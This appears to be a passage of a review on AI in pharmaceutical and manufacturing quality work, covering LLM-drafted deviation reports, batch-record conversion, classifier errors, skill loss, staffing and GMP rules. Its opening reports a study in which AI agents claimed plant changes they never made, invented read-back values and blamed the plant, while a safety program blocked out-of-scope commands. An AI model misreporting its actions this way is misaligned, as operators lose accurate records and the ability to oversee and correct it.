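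Joo and Kim tested agents on their real air-handling plant, where a separate safety program checked every command. The program allowed the agent to change only one setpoint (a target value for the controller) and limited the size and frequency of changes. It also checked whether a person had recently changed anything. In 12 of 14 runs, the agents brought the humidity or temperature into the target range. The program refused 25 of their 61 commands, 15 of them because they named a setpoint the agents were not allowed to change. This was partly because the researchers had not told the agents which setpoint they could use.

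In at least four runs, agents reported changes they had never made. One agent issued no commands for over three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. When it detected that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. An operator relying on these messages might have called a technician to look for a fault that did not exist, or approved the agent's next step believing the earlier ones had worked. Joo and Kim therefore recommend treating the safety program's log, rather than the agent's reports, as the record of what happened.

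## AI in pharmaceutical quality work

If an AI agent reports a machine change it never made, the safety program's log can show the error. Documents in a pharmaceutical plant are harder to check against a separate record because they are often the only evidence of how a batch was made. AI now drafts or processes some of these documents, and quality staff judge text, ratings and suggestions that they used to produce themselves.

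### From author to reviewer

The table shows how AI can change six common quality tasks. A corrective action, such as replacing a faulty valve, is meant to remove the cause of a deviation.

| Task | What the AI produces | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Writing procedures | A draft based on manuals and older procedures | Checks that the steps are correct, workable and complete |
| Completing and reviewing batch records | Data copied from paper, or a list of suspicious entries | Compares entries with the original |
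| Classifying deviations | A proposed risk rating | Accepts or changes the rating |
| Investigating deviations | Similar past cases, possible causes and a draft report | Tests the causes against the evidence and corrects the draft |
| Choosing corrective actions | A list of possible actions | Decides which action would remove the cause |
| Monitoring a running process | A forecast or warning | Decides whether to adjust, stop or carry on |

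Arora's *How Generative AI is Transforming Deviation Management* describes how to draft a deviation report with Microsoft Copilot, an LLM assistant built into Word and other office programs. Quality staff first turn each section of the report into questions, such as when and where the problem was found. The investigator answers them, and Copilot uses prepared prompts to turn the answers into a formatted report. According to Arora, writing, formatting and reviewing reports take up most of the time in an investigation, so quality staff could move "from documenter to decision-maker". Arora reports that an early trial at a contract testing laboratory shortened investigations significantly, but gives no figures.

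With this method the investigator still collects the facts, so errors in the draft are easier to spot. Someone reviewing a report that an LLM drafted straight from the batch record knows less about the case and has to learn about it during the review.

In *Digital and AI Powered Manufacturing & Supply* (2025), Sanofi describes using AI to collect and format data for 3,500 annual product quality reports, each of which reviews a year's production of a medicine. The company aims to cut the time needed to create them by 70%. The time its experts save overall also depends on how long they spend checking the results.

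Such use was far from universal in mid-2026. Anderson, in *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation*, reports a poll of the audience at an online industry discussion. Only 16% said their organisation used AI or automation in GMP documentation with formal governance and human review. Another 28% were piloting limited, low-risk applications. Independent evidence is also scarce. The review *Large language models in healthcare quality management* calls the lack of peer-reviewed validation studies a critical gap, and firms have mostly published small tests and their own accounts.

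### Warnings from a running process

Tablet makers have traditionally checked their processes by testing samples and analysing past batches. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI models that analyse sensor and laboratory data during production. One type uses measurements from the production line to predict how quickly the finished tablets will dissolve. In a typical design, the operator sees the model's output, a confidence score and the readings that most influenced the output. The operator can accept or reject the output, and the software logs overrides.

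An operator who used to look for drift in charts now mainly responds to warnings. If the model misses a slow drift, the operator may miss it too, just as a worker who rechecks only the kettles flagged by a camera misses dents that the camera didn't detect.

Forecasts are easier to check than most other AI outputs in quality work. The laboratory later measures how quickly the tablets dissolve, so the firm finds out how often the model is right. An LLM's suggestion about why a pump failed can rarely be checked so clearly. If technicians replace a seal and the fault does not return, the seal may have been the cause, or the fault may be rare.

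Romero-Obon and colleagues estimate that 35% of companies are piloting or using AI for this kind of monitoring. Their sources include business and trade publications, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

### Turning paper batch records into data

In many medicine plants, operators still write production readings by hand on printed forms, and the record of one batch can exceed 150 pages. In *From Paper to Structured JSON*, Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova (2026) tested a system that converts such records into JSON, a common format for structured data that software can search and compare. All three work for MasterControl, which develops quality software.

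The system first converts the scanned pages, including handwriting, into text. It splits the text into pieces of about 3,000 tokens, and an LLM sorts the content of each piece into types such as tables, calculations and pass/fail results. Conventional software then joins the pieces and checks the structure. The researchers tried the system on three real batch records.

| Record | Pages | Processing time | Step accuracy | Word coverage | Overall confidence score |
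|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule filling | 15 | 6 minutes | 83% | 71% | 89% |
| Packaging | 44 | 52 minutes | 75% | 54% | 82% |
| Tablets | 66 | 32 minutes | 80% | 67% | 89% |

Step accuracy measures how well the system captured the details of each production step, and word coverage measures how much of the original wording appears in the output. The overall score also includes measures on which all three records scored 100%, such as the preservation of calculations and units. These raised the tablet record's overall score to 89%, which the researchers class as "excellent", although its step accuracy was only 80%. A reviewer who sees the overall score first may expect far fewer errors than the record contains.

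Agarwal and colleagues consider the low word coverage acceptable because a separate measure of preserved meaning exceeded 93%. That is reasonable for printed instructions, which software can shorten without losing much meaning, but less convincing for a handwritten temperature, where the exact digits matter.

The system read handwriting with about 85% accuracy. If this applies to whole entries, a record with 200 handwritten entries would contain around 30 errors. These errors would be especially serious because the handwriting shows what operators did, while the printed text mostly describes what they should do.

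The researchers contrast minutes of processing with about three hours of quality review per batch record. But the processing times don't include the review they require qualified staff to do of all the output before it enters validated systems. Splitting the text of a long record can separate a deviation from its corrective action, so the reviewer must check connections between pages as well as individual entries.

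Plants that record data electronically avoid problems with handwriting. Some use review by exception, in which software shows the reviewer only missing entries and entries outside their limits. A common weakness of such flagging systems is that the reviewer never sees a false entry within the limits.

### Asking a production database in plain language

A quality specialist who wants to know which cleaning cycles ran too cold last month may have to ask the IT department for a database query and wait days. Bhetwal, Bastakoti and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Local LLMs for Natural-Language-to-SQL Querying in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, tested whether an LLM could write the query instead. They built an artificial database with about 63,000 rows on batches, equipment and cleaning, and wrote 60 questions about it. A program blocked any query that would change data or use tables outside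 the relevant area.

The researchers tested four small open models on a laptop because many firms do not want to send batch data to an outside provider. Llama 3.1 wrote valid queries for 93% of the questions, Qwen 2.5 Coder for 88%, and Mistral for 25%. Meditron, a model with extra training on medical texts, wrote no valid queries.

A valid query can still return the wrong data. To measure this, the researchers compared the rows that each query returned with those from a reference query they had written themselves:

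*overlap* = *rows in both results* / *rows in either result*

If ten cleaning cycles ran too cold and a query returns eight of them plus two others, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Llama averaged 0.30 and Qwen 0.34.

These scores may exaggerate the problem. For example, correct rows count as different if the answer includes an extra column. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer or larger ones would probably do much better, but they would probably still make some errors of this type. If an LLM misreads "last month" and leaves out the final day, the specialist gets a list that looks complete but is missing a few cycles. A query that failed to run would do less harm, because the specialist would notice.

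### Similar cases and possible causes

Investigating a deviation can take days or weeks, and the same problem may have occurred before at another site or on another shift. Health Data Management's *Fujifilm uses AI to help investigate manufacturing deviations* (2026) describes how the contract manufacturer Fujifilm Biotechnologies uses an LLM in these investigations. The LLM helps staff write consistent reports, searches about two decades of records, and suggests possible root causes and where to start looking. People check the evidence and close the case. Mike Tomasco, the company's chief digital and information officer, gave no error rate or measurement of time saved.

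*Can Foundational Large Language Models Assist with Conducting Pharmaceuticals Manufacturing Investigations?* (Salami, Smith-Goettler and Yadav, 2024), published by the drug maker Merck & Co., describes a small test in which three LLMs had to extract five facts from each of 20 real investigation reports: the date, the manufacturing site, the batches involved, any effect on quality, and the root cause. All three models got every date right. GPT-4 and Claude-2 did better than GPT-3.5 on the other facts. Current LLMs are far more capable than these three, so their errors are now more informative than their scores.

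One error concerned a report that named a product of "Company A" and an independent contract manufacturer in a certain US state, but did not specify the manufacturing site. Claude-2 should have said that the site was not specified, but it answered that the deviation had happened at Company A's own site in that state. When the researchers asked why, the model gave a coherent explanation based on the company and the state. A reviewer who judged the answer by its explanation might well have accepted it.

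In several other cases, GPT-4 and Claude-2 named a contributing cause as the root cause. Salami and colleagues scored these answers as acceptable because they expected better prompts to fix most of them. This mistake matters more in an actual investigation. For example, if an operator missed an alarm because the plant had set it too quietly, retraining the operator would not fix the alarm.

The researchers also tested a search that finds similar cases by comparing the meaning of their descriptions, as factory assistants do with manual pages. Identical descriptions score 1. The closest pairs described related events, but many unrelated pairs also scored around 0.9 because all the texts described deviations in the same industry. Two reports about machines wrongly rejecting good products had very similar descriptions but different root causes. An investigator can therefore use such a search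 to find leads, but a close match is weak evidence of a shared cause.

The Merck test did not examine whether an LLM helps investigators work faster or reach better conclusions. *MSD explores applying generative AI to improve the deviation management process*, by Salami and Vyas, describes a later project at the company, which is known as MSD outside the United States and Canada. The project aims to reduce the time and effort per case with a searchable collection of past deviations.

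Misidentifying the cause of an error can also lead to the wrong fix for the AI itself. Med Device Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Classify* (CAPA stands for corrective and preventive action) gives the example of an LLM that cites an outdated procedure in a draft deviation summary. If the quality team calls this a hallucination, meaning an output with no basis in the sources, the team may rewrite the LLM's instructions. But if the document search supplied the old procedure, the LLM will probably cite it again until somebody removes it from the index.

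### What a fluent draft leaves out

Suppose an LLM drafts the report on the anaesthetic solution that stood at 27 °C for forty minutes. The draft gives the correct temperature and time, identifies a stuck cooling valve and proposes replacing it. It omits that the same tank overheated three weeks earlier and that technicians replaced the valve then. Every sentence in the draft is true, but a reviewer who knew about the earlier event would doubt that replacing the valve again would fix the problem.

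A reviewer can catch a false statement, such as fourteen minutes instead of forty, by checking it against the temperature log. An omission is harder to notice because the reviewer has to know from another source what the report should contain. Checking 20 statements at a minute each takes 20 minutes, while reading a whole batch record may take three hours. Even reading the whole record would not reveal the earlier overheating here, which is in the record of another batch. A thorough search for omissions can therefore take up most of the time the draft was supposed to save.

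Polished text makes gaps in an LLM's draft harder to notice. A hurried colleague often leaves a blank field or a note to look something up, and conventional software may raise an alarm when data are missing, but an LLM can write a smooth paragraph without the missing information. In O'Connell's *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, the consultant Brice Dreamer warns that AI can produce a document that seems finished but has an error where it matters most.

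Tests of these tools should therefore count omissions separately from false statements. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) did this in a related field in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, which used LLMs to analyse the causes of 19 incidents in radiation treatment. Among other measures, they used precision, the share of the model's proposed causes that are correct, and recall, the share of the actual causes that it finds. If experts identify five causes and an LLM names three of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% but its recall is 60%. A reviewer who checks only those three causes will find no errors, even though two causes are missing.

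The question-based method that Arora describes can help because an unanswered question leaves a visible gap, but it only covers what somebody thought to ask about. For the overheated tank, a conventional program could list all alarms, repairs and deviations involving the tank in the past year, and the plant could require the report to address each one. The reviewer would then check the draft against a short list instead of having to notice what is missing. This still depends on complete records and on someone choosing the right period and equipment.

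### A deviation classifier at the wrong site

Some errors are hard to see even with the right documents at hand, because they appear only across many cases. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes one in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026). He does not name the client, so outsiders cannot verify his account.

A European pharmaceutical company built an AI tool to classify deviations. The tool processed the description of an incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk rating and text for the corrective and preventive action. The quality team had to approve each rating, and each looked reasonable.

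During a periodic review, the client and Bhandari compared the ratings by site. At one site, the tool had rated every deviation medium or low, although some should have been rated high. The developers had trained the model on data from a site that made sterile medicines, while this site packaged them. The model relied on words from its training data, such as "sterile", and when these were missing, it rated the deviation medium at most.

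Packaging errors can be dangerous. If a carton shows the wrong strength, a patient may take ten times the intended dose, but a report about the carton has no reason to mention sterility. Many other packaging deviations, such as a crushed box, are minor. An approver who sees mostly minor cases, with low ratings that sound sensible, has little reason to suspect the tool.

Afterwards, the client tightened its change control, the procedure for approving changes to systems and processes. It now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data the model was not trained on. The draft EU annex on AI similarly suggests dividing test data into subgroups by characteristics such as geographical site. Such a test would probably have exposed the problem before anyone had to approve a rating, if it had included the packaging site.

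### Why individual approvals hid the pattern

An approver can catch a wrong rating but cannot tell from a single case that the tool never gives a high one. Suppose 10% of the deviations at a packaging site deserve a high rating and the cases are independent. Even a perfect tool would then have a probability of 0.9ⁿ of giving no high ratings in *n* cases.

| Ratings examined together | Chance that a perfect tool rates none of them high |
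|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 15 | 21% |
| 60 | 0.2% |

If four people approve 15 ratings each over several months, each of them sees a run of low and medium ratings that would not be unusual even if the tool were perfect. Only somebody who looks at all 60 together has strong grounds for suspicion. One approver may notice a wrong rating and raise it to high. Unless somebody collects these overrides, the error looks like an isolated mistake, and the tool keeps making it in cases that go to the other three.

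How the firm groups the ratings also matters. Suppose the sterile site has 140 deviations in the same period and the tool correctly rates 21 of them high. Across both sites, the tool rates 21 of 200 deviations high, compared with the 27 expected if it worked at both. A shortfall of six or more would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the combined figure might not worry anyone. Splitting the ratings by site shows that the tool rated none of the other site's 60 deviations high.

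However, a trend review cannot replace individual approval. The pattern may mean that something is wrong or that a site had an unusually good year, and somebody has to reread the cases to find out which. By then, the firm may have released batches that it would otherwise have investigated more thoroughly. A trend review is also poor at finding an isolated error, such as one serious deviation that a usually reliable tool rated low.

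### Software that looks for trends

AI can also help with trend reviews. *Applying AI/ML to Deviation Trend Analysis* (Coyne, 2026) describes a tool that a quality advisor and a data engineer developed at the drug maker Eli Lilly. The tool groups deviations by the meaning of their titles and descriptions, and an LLM gives each group a name and a short description. Quality staff see the groups on a dashboard, can open the individual deviations, and decide whether a group is a real trend that requires action.

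Coyne argues that the usual categories, which report writers select, hide themes that cut across them. Different reviewers may also find different trends in the same data, whereas the tool gives them all the same groups. This makes reviews more consistent, but everyone may overlook a theme that the grouping misses. Grouping descriptions would not have been enough to expose the faulty classifier in Bhandari's account, because the error was in the ratings, which somebody still had to compare by site.

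Sanofi's Plai.qa, which covers the company's manufacturing network, looks for quality risks in data such as deviations, corrective actions, complaints and inspection findings. Its project lead, Vanessa Fernandes, tells O'Connell (2025) in *Lessons In Quality From Sanofi's Plai.qa* that users must check the original records before acting on a recommendation. Because the tool only advises, Sanofi compared its recommendations with experts' assessments and tested it at several sites instead of putting it through traditional system validation.

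Checking the original records protects against false warnings. It protects less when the AI gives a site with serious problems a low priority, because users then have no recommendation to check. Sanofi partly covers this gap with a separate quality score for every site. Conventional calculations combine 27 indicators into this score each day, replacing assessments based on twice-yearly interviews. Over 400 people use the score each month and can notice a site with a poor score even if the AI has not flagged it.

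## How jobs, skills and staffing change

Checking an AI output against the original records takes time and skill, so a reviewer's ability to refuse the output depends on how many people share the work, how fast they have to do it, and how well they still know the task the AI took over. Interviews and surveys across many firms document these changes fairly well, but most of the detailed evidence is several years old.

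### Who the studies covered

The richest source is *The impact of AI on the workplace*, a study for the OECD by Milanez (2023). Research teams in eight countries prepared 96 case studies in 2021 and 2022, 50 of them in manufacturing and most of the rest in finance. Only 57 of the 343 interviews were with workers, while 60% were with managers, personnel staff or people who had introduced the AI. Firms suggested which systems to study, and some may have picked their successes. The interviews also took place before LLM assistants became common, so they cover cameras and machine control more than these assistants.

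EU-OSHA's programme, which produced the Slovenian, Portuguese and German robot cases, has 16 cases. Five are short descriptions based on a questionnaire. For the other 11, Heinold and colleagues also did 60- to 90-minute interviews. Some of these cases are far from factory work, such as those at a cancer centre and a maker of manure-cleaning robots. Neither collection can show how common a result is.

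Two surveys reached more people than the case studies. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace*, a companion to the case studies, covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. It probably under-represented people who had already lost their jobs to AI. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2026) draws on 36,644 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. It covers all sectors, so its averages may not hold for factories. In 2024, 12% of EU workers used generative AI and 3% used cobots, according to Eurofound's *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs*.

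### Tasks removed and tasks added

In the OECD survey, 70% of employers said AI had automated tasks and 50% said it had created some. Eurofound found that technology was more likely to create tasks than to remove them. Both results can be right, because Eurofound asked workers about technology in general and the OECD asked employers about AI.

Milanez's manufacturing cases show what the remaining work looks like.

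| Plant | What the AI system took over | What workers do now |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian car manufacturer | Checking the dimensions of car bodies | Measure only the bodies it flags |
| Aerospace manufacturer | Inspecting most turbine blades | Load blades, verify results and inspect blades it cannot classify |
| Austrian steel products maker | Straightening steel rods | Enter dimensions, load and unload rods |
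| Austrian medicine manufacturer | Recording incidents on the production line | Concentrate on sterile filling |
| Irish drug manufacturer | Judging when bioreactor seals need replacing | Replace seals when it recommends this |

Inspectors at the car manufacturer used to measure a random sample of car bodies. They now measure only the bodies the camera flags, which does not give the plant an independent check on the camera as a random sample would.

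Some workers also helped build the systems. The aerospace manufacturer assigned a lead inspector to its AI team because someone who knew each defect and whether it could be repaired had to label the training images. However, Milanez found that entirely new tasks, such as assembling training data, mostly went to people with AI skills. Other workers more often gained tasks that already existed elsewhere, such as setting up or monitoring a machine.

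Removing a dull task can make the rest of a job harder. At a German manufacturer, software began recording finished sheet-metal parts in the inventory. Workers who had done this on paper lost a regular break from lifting, and one interviewee reported more physical strain.

EU-OSHA's *Automating cognitive tasks in the workplace using AI-based systems* (2023) gives a more favourable example. At an industrial conglomerate, an X-ray system flags possible soldering faults, an AI model dismisses those it judges to be false alarms, and workers test the remaining pieces by hand. The workers have a smaller backlog and more control over their time, but they can no longer catch a real fault that the model dismisses.

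### Headcount and pay

In 77% of Milanez's cases, the number of jobs in the most affected occupation did not change. In the other 23% it fell, but firms moved people to other work or waited for them to leave. Interviewees in a fifth of all cases said hiring had slowed or would slow.

A Canadian maker of car parts reduced its staff without mass layoffs while its sales grew. Its owner said that the firm once sold $5 million of products with 75 staff and now sells about $20 million with 50. Sales per worker rose from about $67,000 to about $400,000. AI-guided metal cutting was only one reason for that increase, and the staff reduction came largely through retirements.

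In the OECD survey, 15% of workers at manufacturing companies that had adopted AI said they knew someone there who had lost a job because of it. Many of them may know the same former colleague, so 15% is not the share of jobs lost. But the result suggests that the case studies, which drew on volunteer firms and many managers, missed some dismissals. OECD deputy director Pearson (2025) still saw no sign of net job losses in September 2025, but Pearson's slides cite OECD work from 2023.

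Pay stayed the same in 84% of the cases and rose in 15%, mainly in Austria, where collective agreements cover most workers. Workers at the Austrian car manufacturer who retrained as electrical or mechanical technicians earned more. At the steel products maker, existing staff kept their pay, while new recruits earned less because the job now required less skill.

### Less strain, but a faster pace

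The argument that jobs get better is strongest for unpleasant or dangerous work. Before the aerospace manufacturer automated its inspection, inspectors spent eight-hour shifts in a darkened room, looking at turbine blades through a magnifier. At the Canadian car-parts maker, open machines used to throw hot steel chips across the workshop, but the software-controlled ones run with their doors closed. According to the news site DIGIT, 65% of manufacturing respondents in the OECD survey said AI had improved their physical health, and 55% said it had improved their mental health.

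Eurofound also found that people who use generative AI have fewer monotonous tasks and more often assess the quality of their own work. This applied particularly to professionals and managers, so it may be more relevant to a quality specialist than to a press operator. The finding is only an association, and people with varied jobs may have more uses for generative AI.

The main counterargument is that AI increases the pace of work. UNLEASH (2023), a trade publication, reports from the OECD survey that AI was five times more likely to speed up work than to slow it down. Milanez's cases suggest that this is because firms typically used productivity gains to produce more when headcount stayed the same. One manufacturer introduced a camera that finds faults on circuit boards, which let assemblers correct them sooner. Nobody lost a job, but the firm used the time saved to make more boards rather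 than to inspect doubtful ones more closely.

Monitoring is another concern. An American aerospace manufacturer uses cameras to track tools around the factory, and a union representative said the cameras frighten workers even though the union contract forbids using the recordings for discipline. Eurofound reports that workers' ability to influence collective work processes and apply their own ideas has fallen across the workforce as a whole, but it does not attribute the fall to AI.

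Less discretion can also be a relief. Managers at the Irish drug manufacturer used to agonise over whether to change an irregular seal on a bioreactor, because changing it early wastes a seal and changing it late can spoil the product, so they welcomed a tool that settled the question. Milanez describes several similar cases in manufacturing, in which workers felt better because they were no longer to blame for a wrong decision. A firm that names these workers as the final decision-makers makes them responsible again, even if they have stopped examining the seals and no longer make the judgement themselves.

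### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

Bainbridge objected in 1983 to making operators check machines that outperform them, as part of a longer argument about skill. Automation takes over the ordinary cases first because they are the easiest to program, which leaves the operator to watch the system and step in when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and the system tends to fail in unusual situations. The operator therefore needs more skill than before but has fewer chances to practise.

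Practice matters for knowledge as well as for manual skill. Operators remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated system bring skills from years of manual work that their successors won't have. A plant may therefore run well for years before anyone notices that those skills are gone.

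Suppose five technicians repair 200 faults a year on a group of presses, or 40 each. An AI assistant then helps operators fix 90% of the faults themselves. The technicians are left with the 20 faults that the assistant could not solve, or four each. If the firm cuts the team to two, each technician gets more practice, with ten faults a year, but the team loses half its experience when one of them retires.

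A worker who rechecks only the kettles that an inspection camera flags gets plenty of practice in judging marked spots, but none in searching an unmarked kettle for a dent. If the camera breaks down, the worker has to do that search.

### Evidence of skill loss

Milanez reports higher or broader skill requirements in 30% of the cases, lower ones in 9%, and no change in most of the others. The reductions were concentrated in manufacturing. If nearly all of them occurred there, they affected about one in six manufacturing cases.

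At the Austrian steel products maker, learning to straighten rods used to take weeks or months, but a manager said that workers no longer needed a deeper understanding of the process. The firm expected conflict with its experienced workers, so it kept them away from the new machines, although they were the people most likely to recognise an odd result. It recruited younger people to run the machines, transferred 80% of the old team to another department and let the rest retire.

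These reports describe what jobs require, but neither Milanez nor Heinold and colleagues tested workers' skills before and after automation. The closest thing to a rate of skill loss comes from a personnel manager at an Austria-based insurer, who expected staff to lose the skill of sorting documents by hand within two years if the firm did not maintain it. To measure the loss in a factory, researchers could turn the camera off, give the same set of kettles to inspectors who usually work with it and inspectors who work without it, and repeat the test every few months.

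Heinold and colleagues found isolated cases of deskilling, which they describe as a conscious choice by companies to stop teaching a skill that the technology had made redundant. This can be sensible for a skill like straightening rods, since anyone can measure whether a rod is straight. Losing the skill of inspecting turbine blades is more serious, because only a trained inspector can classify some defects.

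The aerospace manufacturer expected to need fewer inspectors but planned to keep a core group, because otherwise nobody could check whether the machine was inspecting correctly. Such a group needs regular practice to stay competent. The Austrian car manufacturer's old random sample would provide it, and measuring some unflagged car bodies by hand would also test the camera.

### How staffing affects the power to refuse

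A small team makes each refusal harder. With three inspectors at a station, one can spend five minutes on a doubtful product while the other two keep the line moving. An inspector working alone, as in the Silverline pilot, has to let products queue or decide quickly, and has no colleague at the station to give a second opinion.

Skill loss similarly affects the larger decision of whether to stop using the AI. If experienced staff can still do the work by hand, a plant manager who distrusts the camera can switch it off and accept slower production. If nobody can, switching it off means stopping the line. The manager formally controls the system in both cases, but in the second has a strong reason to keep trusting it.

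Staffing cuts can still leave each reviewer with more time if the AI reduces the work by a larger share than the firm reduces staff. One developer of an AI system for a Canadian manufacturer left workers 10% of the easy cases to give them a mental break. By Bainbridge's reasoning, these cases also help workers by showing them what normal results look like.

### Training for the tool and for the task

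Training after the introduction of AI ranged from short demonstrations to long programmes for a new occupation. The Austrian car manufacturer offered educational leave or scholarships to workers it no longer needed for measuring. Those who declined moved to less skilled jobs. In Eurofound's survey, 13% of EU workers said they needed more training to do their job well.

Suppliers often design AI tools so that workers need hardly any training to use them. The developer of a system at a Japanese manufacturer said that workers could operate it with little more than a mouse click. This makes the tool cheap to introduce, but a person can learn to operate it in a minute without learning when to reject its results. To learn that, a new inspector has to handle good and faulty products and find out afterwards which judgements were right. A firm that recruits unskilled workers because the tool is easy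 to use may skip the training they need to review its results.

### Consultation and a Canadian agreement

Workers can influence staffing and training most easily before a system arrives. The OECD found that training and consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers, although firms that consult may also be better employers in other ways. But Eurofound reports that 21% of EU employees have neither formal representation nor meetings where they can express their views. A 2024 EU-OSHA survey of workplaces also found a lack of consultation on AI, according to Eurofound's *'Don't use AI for the sake of AI'*.

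Employees elect works councils to represent them within a firm. These councils have a legal right to information in Austria and stronger rights to a say in decisions in Germany. The Austrian medicine manufacturer involved its works council from the beginning, and the developer spent whole days explaining how the AI worked and what to watch out for. The steel products maker also gave its works council advance notice, but the firm had bought a finished machine and the council could change little. Petzlberger, who researched the Austrian cases, concludes that works councils need technical support to oversee AI projects effectively.

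In Canada, a manufacturing union representative gave Milanez the wording of a collective agreement on new technology. The employer must give the union 90 days' notice of a change that will affect employees. It must describe the technology and state the starting date, the number and type of employees affected, and the effect on their conditions or job security. If it does not provide this information, it may not go ahead with the change, and it must reinstate anyone it has displaced and repay lost wages.

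These penalties are unusually strong and would give a union time to negotiate over a plan to replace three inspectors with one. But the listed information concerns jobs and working conditions, and does not specifically include how long a reviewer will have for each item or how inspectors will stay in practice. A union that wants reviewers to have a real chance to refuse would have to raise those points itself.

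An agreement also depends on someone recognising that a change has begun. Since 1984, an agreement at a British manufacturer has required it to involve the union when new technology is likely to alter tasks, pay or the number of jobs. Managers said they had consulted the union about AI, but neither of the two union officials interviewed knew of any such discussions. Milanez suggests that talks may have happened locally, or that part of the explanation may be that AI was introduced gradually and experimentally. A camera on trial beside a human inspector changes nobody's job at first, but the plant may already depend on it by the time the inspector retires and is not replaced.

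## What the rules require of the human decision-maker

Unions and employers can negotiate how a plant uses AI, but the law already determines who must approve a batch of medicine. The approver's duty is the same whether a person or an LLM drafted the records. Rules specific to AI are newer, and those that deal most directly with human review do not apply yet.

### The US quality unit

In the United States, the decision on a medicine belongs to a department rather than a named individual. The federal regulation *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR) gives the quality unit the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, half-finished materials and finished drugs. The unit must also approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, as well as any drug that another company makes under contract.

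The eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires a firm's quality unit to review and approve all production and control records before the firm releases a batch. The firm must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if the batch has already shipped, and extend the investigation to other batches and products that may be connected with the discrepancy. A quality unit that approved the earlier draft report, which omitted the tank's previous overheating, would probably have failed in this duty.

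Neither section specifies how to review a record, how long a review should take or how many of the errors it should find.

### What a Qualified Person may rely on

The EU makes one person, the Qualified Person, responsible for certifying a batch, but that person has to check very little personally. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), which has applied since April 2016, requires the Qualified Person to personally ensure three things before certification: that the firm's manufacturing licence permits certification, that the firm has met any extra duties under national law, and that the certification is recorded in a register.

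The Qualified Person is responsible for 21 other points, but may delegate the work on them to trained staff or outside firms. These points include whether the records are complete, the processes are still validated, the laboratory results meet the specification, and investigations have gone far enough to support certification. A Qualified Person may therefore certify the batch of anaesthetic without reading its batch record, but they need "on-going assurance" that their reliance on the firm's quality system is well founded.

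Batch records are long, and a medicine may pass through several sites in different countries before anyone certifies it, so Qualified Persons at different sites can share responsibility under a written agreement. If outside auditors inspect a supplier, the Qualified Person does not have to repeat the audit, but should ensure that somebody has assessed and approved the report in writing. Qualified Persons must also know in detail the production steps they take responsibility for, and be able to prove continuous training, including on technical advances. That training could reasonably cover an AI tool the plant uses to rate deviations.

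The annex does not mention AI. On a natural reading, a firm can delegate these tasks to a person or a company but not to software. AI can still influence the decision through the quality system that the Qualified Person relies on. For example, the Qualified Person can certify a batch despite an unexpected deviation if the materials and the product meet their registered specifications and the impact is negligible according to a risk assessment, which an LLM might have drafted. The Qualified Person should also know of every deviation that could affect compliance, but if a classifier has rated a serious one as minor, perhaps nobody will tell them about it.

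### The Purolea warning letter

On 2 April 2026, the FDA applied the quality unit's duties to the use of AI in a warning letter to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. According to *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A master record contains the instructions for making every batch of a product, so one error in it can affect them all.

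The FDA found that the firm had failed to check whether these documents were accurate and complied with GMP. This failure violated the quality unit's duty to approve procedures and specifications. That duty covers all such documents, including those a consultant or an employee writes, so the agency did not need a special rule for AI to find a violation.

The inspectors, who visited in October 2025, also found that the firm had not validated its processes before distributing its drugs. The firm replied that it did not know the law required this because its AI agent had not flagged it. The FDA gave this as an example of overreliance on AI. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent.

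Such clearance would catch a wrong temperature in a procedure if the representative compared it with a reliable source. It might not have caught the missing validation, because a reviewer who only checked the AI-written documents for mistakes could have found none and still not known that the law also required validation. The representative therefore needs to know the rules independently of the AI. The FDA partly addressed this by advising the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit its whole operation before asking the agency to close the case.

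The case is weak evidence about AI, however, because the firm had so many other problems that it might well have skipped validation without AI. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that exposed production to the outdoors when open. The firm released products without testing them for microbes, and accepted suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two of its products, for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved drugs.

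The published letter does not identify the AI agent or describe an error in what it wrote, so the case cannot show how well AI drafts procedures. It shows more clearly that a firm remains legally responsible for a requirement its AI tool omitted, just as it would if a consultant had forgotten it. Nobody has seen how the clearance would work at this plant, because the firm had already stopped making drugs.

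### Generative AI in the draft EU annex

The EU's manufacturing rules for medicines do not yet deal specifically with AI. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft, would add rules that do. The EMA's inspectors wrote it with PIC/S, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. Until revised rules take effect, a 2011 annex on computerised systems covers AI along with other software, as the quality-software supplier Scilife points out.

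The draft covers trained models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would permit only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, firms should not use generative AI, including LLMs, in critical applications. They may use it for other GMP work if qualified, trained staff always take responsibility for making sure its outputs are suitable.

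The draft rules do not list which tasks are critical, and some are hard to classify. A quality unit or Qualified Person relies on a deviation report when deciding about a batch, so an inspector could regard drafting the report as critical. The firm could reply that the LLM has no direct impact because a quality specialist corrects and signs the report. If the inspector accepted this, the specialist's review would be both the reason for permitting the LLM and the main protection against its errors. Signing reports without checking them would undermine both.

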